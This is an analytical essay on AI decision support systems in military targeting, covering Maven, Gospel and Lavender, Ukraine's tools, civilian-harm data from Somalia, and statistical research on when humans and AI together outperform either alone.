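# Decision support systems as a second opinion in military decisions: joint accuracy, disagreement, audit trails and responsibility

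## What a decision support system does, and when its output is a second opinion

A decision support system is software that analyses data and offers a finding or a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Hospitals use such systems to help with diagnosis, and businesses use them to plan production. Armed forces use them for maintenance, supply and war games. They also use them to choose whom and what to attack, which is the use that causes the most concern.

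Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish three functions. The software can describe, for instance by flagging relevant items in a mass of intelligence; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommend a course of action or a target. One product may do all three, but describing and recommending are very different. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives two examples in its observations on its 2024 report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. One output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other gives 85 percent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and advises striking it with long-range artillery. After the classification, someone still has to work out whether the vehicle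 is hostile and what to do about it, whereas the recommendation already includes most of those judgements.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that the word "support" presumes a benefit, when some of these systems may weaken the human role. They keep the term because everyone else uses it. The ICRC describes the systems more neutrally, saying that they do not make decisions but often influence them significantly.

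### From decision trees to language models

Militaries have used decision support systems since the field began. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* names SAGE, a North American air defence network completed in 1962, as probably the first computerised data-driven system. Academic study of these systems developed in business schools. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton of Harvard had marketing and production managers use a computer model to plan the output of laundry equipment. The name dates from 1971, when Gorry and Scott Morton used it for aids to decisions that no fixed procedure can settle. *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)* reprints a 1970 definition that describes a set of procedures for processing data and judgments to help a manager decide. The military definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt is nearly identical, but replaces the manager with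 decision-makers along the chain of command.

According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the systems of the 1970s relied heavily on intricate decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a conclusion. Such rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can trace how it reached that output. A typical use is calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

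Machine learning software derives its rules from examples: developers give it a large set, often with labels, and it fits a statistical model to them. The ICRC explains that such a system identifies an object as a missile by how closely the object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. The rule cannot simply be looked up, because nobody wrote it, and the model may fail on material unlike its examples. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany. Project Maven, an American programme that began in 2017, applied this kind of image analysis to drone footage.

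Large language models, which learn statistical patterns from text and generate new text, are the latest addition to decision support systems. Vendors including Scale AI and Palantir advertise military products that use them to analyse intelligence and draft courses of action. Probasco and colleagues object to the breadth of some early demonstrations, because an operator who can ask a system about anything will eventually ask about something nobody has tested it on.

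### Informing an attack and carrying one out

A decision support system produces information for a person, who then decides whether to carry out a particular attack. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons.

Suppose an autonomous weapon and a decision support system each misidentify a civilian as a combatant. The weapon attacks unless something prevents it. With the decision support system, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The two therefore need different safeguards. For autonomous weapons, people set limits beforehand on target types, area and duration, and build in ways to stop the weapon. For decision support, safety depends on whether users can challenge,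 correct or disregard the output.

The same equipment can fall on either side of the line, depending on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. Even when a person has the final say, they may exercise little judgment. Zhou and Greipl (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* that the way the newer systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgment, and Nadibaidze and colleagues worry that people may become "rubber stamps" when the battle moves fast.

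The targeting cycle, the sequence of work that leads to an attack and follows it, helps show where the software is used. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases. First, commanders and planners set their objectives. Second, staff identify possible targets, list them and choose suitable weapons. Third, forces locate the target and attack it. Fourth, somebody assesses the damage. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones.

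Autonomous weapons are used only in the attack phase, whereas decision support can be used in any phase of the targeting cycle. Its use in setting overall goals is still mostly aspirational, but it is already used to draw up target lists. Software can flag a person whose daily movements and contacts resemble those of known suspects, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems reportedly nominate buildings and people respectively. During an attack, software can track a target or show which weapons are available, and afterwards it can help estimate the damage. The early phases matter more than their distance from the attack suggests. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so by the time a commander orders an attack, many people, and now software, have processed much of what the commander knows about the target.

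### Nominating, reading and criticising

In a hypothetical case, an analyst watching drone video thinks a vehicle is a rocket launcher. The analyst's job is to examine the evidence and judge what it shows. The decision support system labels the vehicle a probable water tanker. A commander, who has the authority to order or refuse an attack, has not yet decided.

Whether that label is a second opinion depends on what the armed force uses the tool for. One use is nomination, in which the software searches the data and proposes candidates, and a person approves or rejects each one. The human judgment then comes second and is a judgment of the tool's proposal. The ICRC warns that when one system merges many steps of analysis, the person's only choice may be whether to rely on it. Nomination also determines what people see. A tool that nominated launchers and had classed this vehicle as a tanker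 would never have shown it to the analyst.

The tool can instead provide a second reading, after the analyst has examined the video and committed to an initial judgment. The analyst then sees the software's finding and makes the final decision. Experimenters call this the judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used it because comparing the judgments before and after the advice shows how far people relied on it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models a version it calls using AI for a second opinion, in which the person works through every case alone and consults the tool only when unsure. The consultation still adds work, because the person has already done the case alone. This version also misses the errors of analysts who are confident but wrong, because they never consult the tool.

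The software can also criticise the analyst's argument by raising objections to it, and need not offer an answer of its own. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government research agency, runs a programme of this kind called REASON. Probasco and colleagues describe it as intended to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions to improve their findings and arguments. For the vehicle in the video, a useful objection might be that the analyst has not explained what rules out a tanker.

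A tool's output is a second opinion only if a person has already formed a first one. Second reading and criticism meet this condition because the output tests an existing human judgment. In nomination, the machine's opinion comes first, so the person who checks it, however carefully, provides the second opinion. Criticism is a less independent check than second reading because the software works from the analyst's own argument. It can expose a gap in that argument without providing separate evidence about the vehicle.

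### Why it matters who has seen what

Agreement between an analyst and a tool is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. For example, each might misjudge whether a vehicle is a launcher one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, then in 25 cases they are on average both right 16 times and both wrong once, so when they agree, they are right 16 times out of 17. If the analyst instead sees the tool's label first and always adopts it, they agree every time and are wrong together one time in five. Their agreement then looks like confirmation but adds no evidence beyond the tool's label.

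In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) formally state the assumption that the human judgment H and the algorithm's output A are independent given the truth X. If a launcher is real, for example, learning that the analyst missed it does not make it more likely that the tool missed it too. They link this assumption to an idealised setting in which neither side has access to the other's output, and concede that many real deployments will not meet it. The assumption can fail even when the outputs are kept apart, because dust that hides a launcher may cause both the analyst and the software to miss it.

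There is some evidence that a person and an AI are more accurate together when they judge separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on ten datasets, four of them medical and none military. In one, a person received the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke any tie. The separate arrangement was more accurate on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. However, it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so the gain cannot be attributed to independence alone.

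### Four combinations of right and wrong

On a yes-or-no question, an analyst and a tool can both be right, both be wrong, or only one of them can be right, which could be either the analyst or the tool. In each of these four cases the final decision can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Medicine has better counts of these patterns than the military. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyse, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions, first alone and then with the output of a real AI tool. Adding up the counts gives the following.

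| Doctor's initial judgment | Tool's output | Number of readings | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,637 | 6,464 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,494 | 954 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,078 | 827 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1,371 | 245 |

In the bottom row, doctor and tool agreed on the wrong answer in 13 percent of readings, with no disagreement to signal the error. Most of the danger that people discuss lies in the two middle rows, where disagreement at least shows that something is wrong. If the errors of doctor and tool had been unrelated, they would have been wrong together in about 6 percent of readings. The doctors committed to their readings before seeing the tool's output, so copying cannot explain the excess. Presumably some clips were hard for both.

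The launcher case belongs in one of the middle rows if the question is "Is this a launcher?" The analyst answers yes and the tool's label implies no, so exactly one of them is right. Both could be wrong if the question were "What is this vehicle?", since it might be a fuel truck.

The middle rows also show where two well-known tendencies cause errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool more than its accuracy warrants. It typically leads a person to give up a correct initial judgment for a wrong output, as the endoscopists did in 540 readings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when the tool is the better guide. It can lead a person to keep a wrong answer when the tool's answer was right. This pattern occurred in 251 readings, although Campagner and colleagues attribute it to people anchoring on their own first answer, which they could do without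 disliking machines.

Counts like these do not by themselves show that a person relies too much on the tool or is averse to it. A sensible person who follows a generally accurate tool will sometimes follow it into an error. An override, a final decision that goes against the tool's output, is not in itself a sign of aversion. Sticking to one's own judgment leads to the wrong decision in the third row and the right one in the second, and on any single occasion the two cases look identical until the truth is known.

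### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Discussions of military software often conflate responsibility, liability and accountability. Responsibility, in the moral sense, means being open to praise or blame. Liability means being subject to legal sanction or a duty to compensate. Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask. A commander may have to explain a strike to a superior without deserving blame or facing any penalty. An analyst who glanced at the video and guessed may deserve blame even if the guess was correct and no court takes up the case.

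None of the three passes to the software. The ICRC's position, based on international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), is that people must decide whether a person or object is a lawful target, and that they and their commanders are responsible and accountable for that decision. It also admits that how these systems work and how people use them may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. If the commander orders an attack on the vehicle, they will have to account for the order whether the vehicle carried rockets or water. Blame and punishment depend on further facts, including what the analyst reported and what the commander did about the tool's label.

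## Targeting systems in use: who judges first

The Maven Smart System is the American armed forces' main software for finding and attacking targets. It grew out of Project Maven's work on drone footage and is built mainly by the data company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The software works largely by nominating targets, so an analyst often sees a target only after the software has labelled it.

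### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a rocket launcher stands at the edge of a village. Maven first needs data about the place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The data can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and Maven puts them all on one map. Analysts used to collect this material from separate terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says this took 97 percent of their time and left 3 percent for analysis.

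Next, computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan the satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If a user then selects the launcher as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it, using constraints such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

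CSIS takes this sequence from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which go straight from the choice of weapon to the order. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, adds two steps. Soldiers filter the potential targets down to the lawful ones, and the chain of command approves a request to strike. A military lawyer normally advises on such requests, since the law requires attackers to verify their targets. Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use, so it is unclear whether the lawyer and the commander look at the drone video themselves or see only a label, a location and the analyst's confirmation. If they see only those, the analyst is the only person who has checked the software's reading of the image.

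Who judges first depends on the question. The software judges first whether there is a launcher in the picture, and the analyst gives the second opinion. A person still judges first whether to attack the launcher, although the software's yellow box has already drawn that person's attention to it.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military attacks, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim of harm. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is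 true, treating it as hostile was a mistake. A person made that judgment in the middle of a raid, about a vehicle nobody had noticed until the software flagged it.

With large language models, software may also make the first judgment on such questions. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. If a model's output suggests that the launcher's crew is preparing to fire, the analyst starts from the software's assessment of the threat as well as its identification of the object.

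The software's first judgment is unreliable. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Snow, dense foliage and decoys lower Maven's accuracy, and in desert terrain it can fall below 30 percent, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). People can correct some of these errors. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that a change in the weather had degraded an algorithm's results and worked with the developers to improve it. But they could do so only because they knew what the output should look like, and an analyst who sees only what the software flags has fewer chances to learn that.

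### How fast, and with how many people

Most published claims about Maven are about speed. The best known comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that builds up from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco watched one of the development exercises and interviewed participants, whom she does not quote by name. She presents the result as a gain in efficiency and gives no error rate for either cell.

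The claim has become stronger as it has been repeated. Airwars quotes the NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, as saying that the 20-person team had exceeded the 2003 cell. Similarly, Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. But the Airwars article, again drawing on Whitworth, reports that Maven can already do this. If a cell of 20 people worked at that rate, with one person on each decision, each decision would get 72 seconds.

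The largest figure comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS traces a fivefold gain in targeting speed to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, so both figures may come from the same official. It is also unclear what processing a target involves. At 5,000 a day, that is one target every 17 seconds around the clock, but the time a person spends on each depends on how many people share the work.

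Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to favour it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and he may have been right to accept what he saw. We would need to know how many bad nominations he received, and how many he rejected, to tell whether he was still providing a second opinion.

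Maven could plausibly improve human review. If Cukor is right about the 97 percent, software that gathers the data could give analysts many times longer to think about each target. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, though it cites no test of this. But an armed force can instead use the saved time to review more targets or employ fewer reviewers, which are the gains Maven's supporters advertise.

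Some of the old delays may have been useful. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This was surely inefficient and prone to error, as Probasco says, but each transfer may also have shown the target to someone who could object. Putting everything on one screen removes any such chances to object unless someone deliberately restores them.

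### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On the night of 2 February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car, and the American military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was to blame, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. That statement concerns only this strike, though Airwars takes it as an admission about American strikes in general. It does not establish whether a person or the software first picked out the target.

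The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of these tools by the United States. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, reportedly including a school in Minab. By early April the total had passed 12,000, according to Manson's interview in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She says CENTCOM has confirmed that it uses a variety of AI tools but has not named Maven. She reports that the system is Maven, working with Anthropic's language model, Claude.

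Officials say that people stay in charge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the American campaign, as saying on 11 March that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, while AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Palantir also says, in tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Both statements could be true even if the software judged first, because a person can make every final decision from a list that the software drew up.

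The pace of the first day's strikes is weaker evidence of hurried review than it looks. According to NDTV's *Software That Rained Death On Iran*, the software had prepared more than 1,000 strike options before the first bombs fell. NDTV gets Maven's origins wrong, so its account needs some caution, but planners plausibly had a list ready. If so, they could have spent days reviewing each target and still struck them all within 24 hours.

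The pace of strikes after the prepared list ran down is a better guide. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That is far below the 5,000 a day that Maven can supposedly process, which suggests that target processing did not limit the campaign. The gap could mean that people rejected most nominations, that aircraft and munitions ran short, or that many of the processed "targets" were never serious candidates. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed. Manson herself points out that the scale of the bombing need not be due to AI.

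### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system has proposed buildings and other sites in Gaza as targets so fast that Israeli officers have compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets, had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas.

Lavender's first judgment settles much more of the decision to attack than Maven's does when it marks a vehicle in an image. Labeling a man a "Hamas operative" comes close to settling whether he may be attacked, because a fighter in an armed group is in principle a lawful target. The label is also harder to check, because an analyst can see whether a picture shows a truck but has to go through the intelligence behind a name to find out whether a man is a fighter.

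Most of what is known about those checks comes from anonymous officers, whose accounts the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, got through dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Others said they mostly confirmed that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denies this. In a statement the Guardian published at the time, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

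These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but less about how targets were checked, because officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. Records of how long analysts spent on each file and how often they rejected a name would be better evidence of the checking than either the testimony or the denial.

Choices made before the 20-second reviews probably mattered more than the reviews themselves, which have had most of the attention. Lavender scored people, and somebody had to decide how high a score made a person a target, and so how much doubt was acceptable, before any analyst opened a file. The officers told +972 that the number of targets rose and fell with that threshold. They also said that when commanders defined an operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

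The rules of engagement then determined how many bystanders an attack could put at risk. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. Under that order, even if an analyst spent an hour on a file and correctly concluded that the man was a low-ranking militant, the strike on his home could still go ahead with his family and neighbours inside. A longer review, though it helps people whom the software has misidentified, does not protect those who live next to somebody it has identified correctly.

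### Ukraine

In Ukraine, whether a person or software judges first varies from target to target. The country's main battlefield system, Delta, is a shared digital map that collects reports from soldiers, drone crews and sensors. When a drone pilot sees a tank and enters it on the map, the pilot has judged first, and the software only passes the report on.

With other tools, the software makes the first identification. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukrainian forces received a basic version of Maven to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars says the results were mixed. Ukraine's defence ministry has since introduced its own software, Avengers, to detect military equipment in video.

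The same map can therefore show one tank that a pilot and the software each recognised separately, and another that the pilot looked at only because the software had drawn a box there. Both may have the same symbol, although only the first was identified independently by both the pilot and the software.

### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

Supporters often argue that these systems protect civilians by making attacks more precise. Airwars and the Intercept, an American news site, looked for this effect in early use of Maven and did not find it. They published their analysis in November 2026, and the Intercept's version is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

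Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where the United States had stationed special forces. The analysis compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), an obscure website's summary of the Intercept article. The last row is calculated by division.

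| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The higher toll is less certain than the increase in strikes, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine incidents. With numbers that small, chance alone could produce a change from one in seven to a little over one in five.

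Maven could have caused more strikes without making any single strike less accurate. It was meant to find more targets and speed up the work, and The Intercept considers the increase in strikes consistent with that. But the rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to an earlier article in The Intercept (2020). Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

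These changes would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without Maven. The designation came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period is mostly under the old rules and the "after" period entirely under the new ones. A month-by-month count would help separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven. If strikes had already jumped in the spring of 2017, the rules would be the likelier cause. A second jump after December would point more towards Maven, or towards something else that changed that winter.

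The choice of Somalia also makes Maven's effect harder to judge. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If commanders there already accepted more risk, civilian harm might have been high whatever software they used. The analysis acknowledges most of these difficulties, and the Intercept concedes that isolating AI's role is nearly impossible as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The missing data also weakens the opposite claim, that Maven made targeting safer.

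According to Bot Mutiny, the article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures. American forces have long disputed how many civilians they killed in Somalia. The War Horse, an American news site that covers the military, reported in 2020 that Africa Command had admitted to four civilian deaths in the whole campaign, all in two strikes in 2018 and 2019. Both strikes came after Maven arrived, but four deaths are too few to show a trend.

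A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military would need to know which strikes used Maven, and its answer about al-Rawi suggests that it sometimes does not know.

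## When a person and a tool together are more accurate than either

Even a fair comparison of strikes with and without Maven would show only whether the software helps the people who use it, not whether those people improve on the software. Complementarity requires the person and the tool together to be more accurate than either alone.

A person using a tool can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the tool alone. If an analyst identifies 60 percent of vehicles correctly, a tool 90 percent, and the analyst using the tool 80 percent, then the tool has helped the analyst a great deal, but the analyst is rejecting some of the tool's correct answers. This alone does not justify letting the tool decide, since the law may require a person to do so.

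### Who corrects whom

Campagner and colleagues write each case as three digits, for the initial judgment, the tool's output and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose that in the launcher case the analyst says launcher, the tool says water tanker, and the final decision follows the analyst. The pattern is 101 if the vehicle is a launcher and 010 if it is a tanker.

Two conditions compare how probable these patterns are:

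- **Human correction:** Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the final decision follows the person against the tool, the person is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the final decision follows the tool against the person, the tool is right more often than wrong.

Their main theorem assumes that the final decision never departs from a judgment that the person and the tool share. On that assumption, complementarity holds exactly when both conditions hold. The proof needs only subtraction. The assumption rules out the patterns 001 and 110, which leaves:

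- Pr(final decision right) = Pr(111) + Pr(101) + Pr(011)
- Pr(tool right) = Pr(111) + Pr(011) + Pr(010)
- Pr(person right) = Pr(111) + Pr(101) + Pr(100)

The final decision's lead in accuracy over the tool is therefore Pr(101) − Pr(010), which is positive exactly when human correction holds. Its lead over the person is Pr(011) − Pr(100), which is positive exactly when algorithmic correction holds. Cases in which the person and the tool agree cancel out, so both leads depend on how people settle disagreements.

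The theorem assumes nothing about how the person thinks or how the tool works. It applies to an analyst who weighs each case and to a fixed rule, such as attacking only when both the person and the tool recommend it. If we know which of the two is more accurate, we need to check only one condition, because a team that is more accurate than the better one is also more accurate than the other. When the tool is more accurate than its users, that condition is human correction.

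However, accuracy gives every error the same weight. Mistaking a tanker for a launcher may kill the tanker's driver, while the opposite error may leave a launcher free to fire. A team could satisfy both conditions by catching many missed launchers, even if it also mislabelled a few more tankers as launchers. An armed force that cares about the difference would have to count the patterns separately for launchers and other vehicles.

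### Knee scans and bowel lesions

Campagner and colleagues apply the framework to seven sets of medical data, all from doctors who made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output.

In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. When they disagreed with the tool, they kept their own view 440 times and were right in 202, so human correction failed. They switched to the tool's answer only 67 times and were right in 46, so algorithmic correction held. Their accuracy was 76 percent without the tool and 77 percent with it, but they would have reached 80 percent by always adopting its answer.

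The endoscopists who diagnosed colorectal lesions did much better. They were right in 954 of the 1,205 readings in which they kept their own view, and in 827 of the 1,367 in which they switched. Both conditions held, and the final accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 77 percent for the doctors alone and 73 percent for the tool alone. Their tool was less accurate than the one in the knee study, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

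Neither group quite met the theorem's assumption. The radiologists departed from a shared judgment 12 times and the endoscopists 418 times. Campagner and colleagues provide an exact test for such data. The margin of human correction and the margin of algorithmic correction must each exceed the number of times people overturned a correct shared judgment (110) minus the number of times they corrected a wrong one (001).

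For the knee scans, the result is 11 − 1 = 10. The margin for algorithmic correction is 25, which is enough, but the margin for human correction is −36, which is too low. For the colorectal clips, the result is 173 − 245 = −72, which means that departures from shared judgments helped. Both margins there (703 and 287) are easily large enough.

The 245 rescues are odd because neither the doctor nor the tool started with the right answer. The doctors may have found it by looking at the clip again. If so, second looks may also explain some of the corrections that seem to come from the tool. Counts like these are not enough to separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the tool.

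### The dominance trap

In three of the seven studies, the person and the tool together were more accurate than either alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the number of times the doctors were right and wrong when they disagreed with the tool and kept their own view, and when they switched to the tool's.

| Study | AI | Doctors | Tool | Together | Kept own view: right / wrong | Switched: right / wrong |
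|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76 | 80 | 77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heartbeat (ECG) | Simulated | 59 | 70 | 66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | Simulated | 73 | 83 | 78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation, endoscopy | Simulated | 78 | 81 | 80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | Simulated | 83 | 80 | 84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
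| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79 | 78 | 88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77 | 73 | 80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In all four failures, the tool was more accurate than the doctors, and the unmet condition was human correction. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". On their account, a strong tool discourages people from stepping in, so they stop catching its mistakes.

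Their own counts fit this account badly, because they show that these doctors overrode the tool too much. If doctors had stopped stepping in, their main error would have been giving up a correct view for a wrong output. Across the four failures, they did that 169 times, but they kept a wrong view against a correct output 1,339 times, almost eight times as often.

A simpler explanation is that a better tool is harder to override well. In the bleeding-risk study, the tool was right in 68 percent of disagreements. To satisfy human correction, the doctors would have had to be more than twice as likely to keep a correct view as a wrong one. They kept 85 percent of their correct views and 63 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but far from enough. The endoscopists in the colorectal study kept 64 percent of their correct views and only 23 percent of their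 wrong ones. These studies do not show that people become passive when they work with a very good tool, though that may well happen.

Seven studies are too few to establish how often complementarity occurs. Three of them drew on one pool of 274 participants. The X-ray study, which has by far the largest gain, used only 12 images, and its 288 recorded readings do not match the 84 that seven orthopaedists would produce by reading each image once. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real product. The theorem is true by arithmetic, so the data cannot confirm it. The data do show that complementarity is possible with real tools and practising doctors, and which kind of disagreement led to errors when complementarity failed.

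### What the larger collections of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the best-known evidence on how often complementarity occurs. Their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covers 370 measured effects from 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. They express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

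People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people chose among fixed options, as they do when labelling a vehicle.

These averages combine opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI alone beat the people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Similarly, in the seven medical studies, the combination beat both only when the doctors were at least slightly better than the tool.

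One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the split especially clearly because the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73 percent) stayed the same. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, less than the 73 percent they would have scored by always accepting its answer. People identifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but some of the same pattern would appear anyway, because people tend to lose accuracy when they override a tool that is more accurate than they are.

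Their baseline is also slightly biased against the combination. It uses the higher of two measured scores, which is more likely to have been raised by chance, so it tends to overstate how well the better party would do on new cases. This bias probably matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good, and it is unlikely to account for a loss as large as −0.54.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the second gap to −0.20 but did not eliminate it.

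Much less evidence supports the second figure. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects included a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether people made the AI's answers worse. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction. A second AI agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions it checked and 83 percent of the decisions about full papers, but people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

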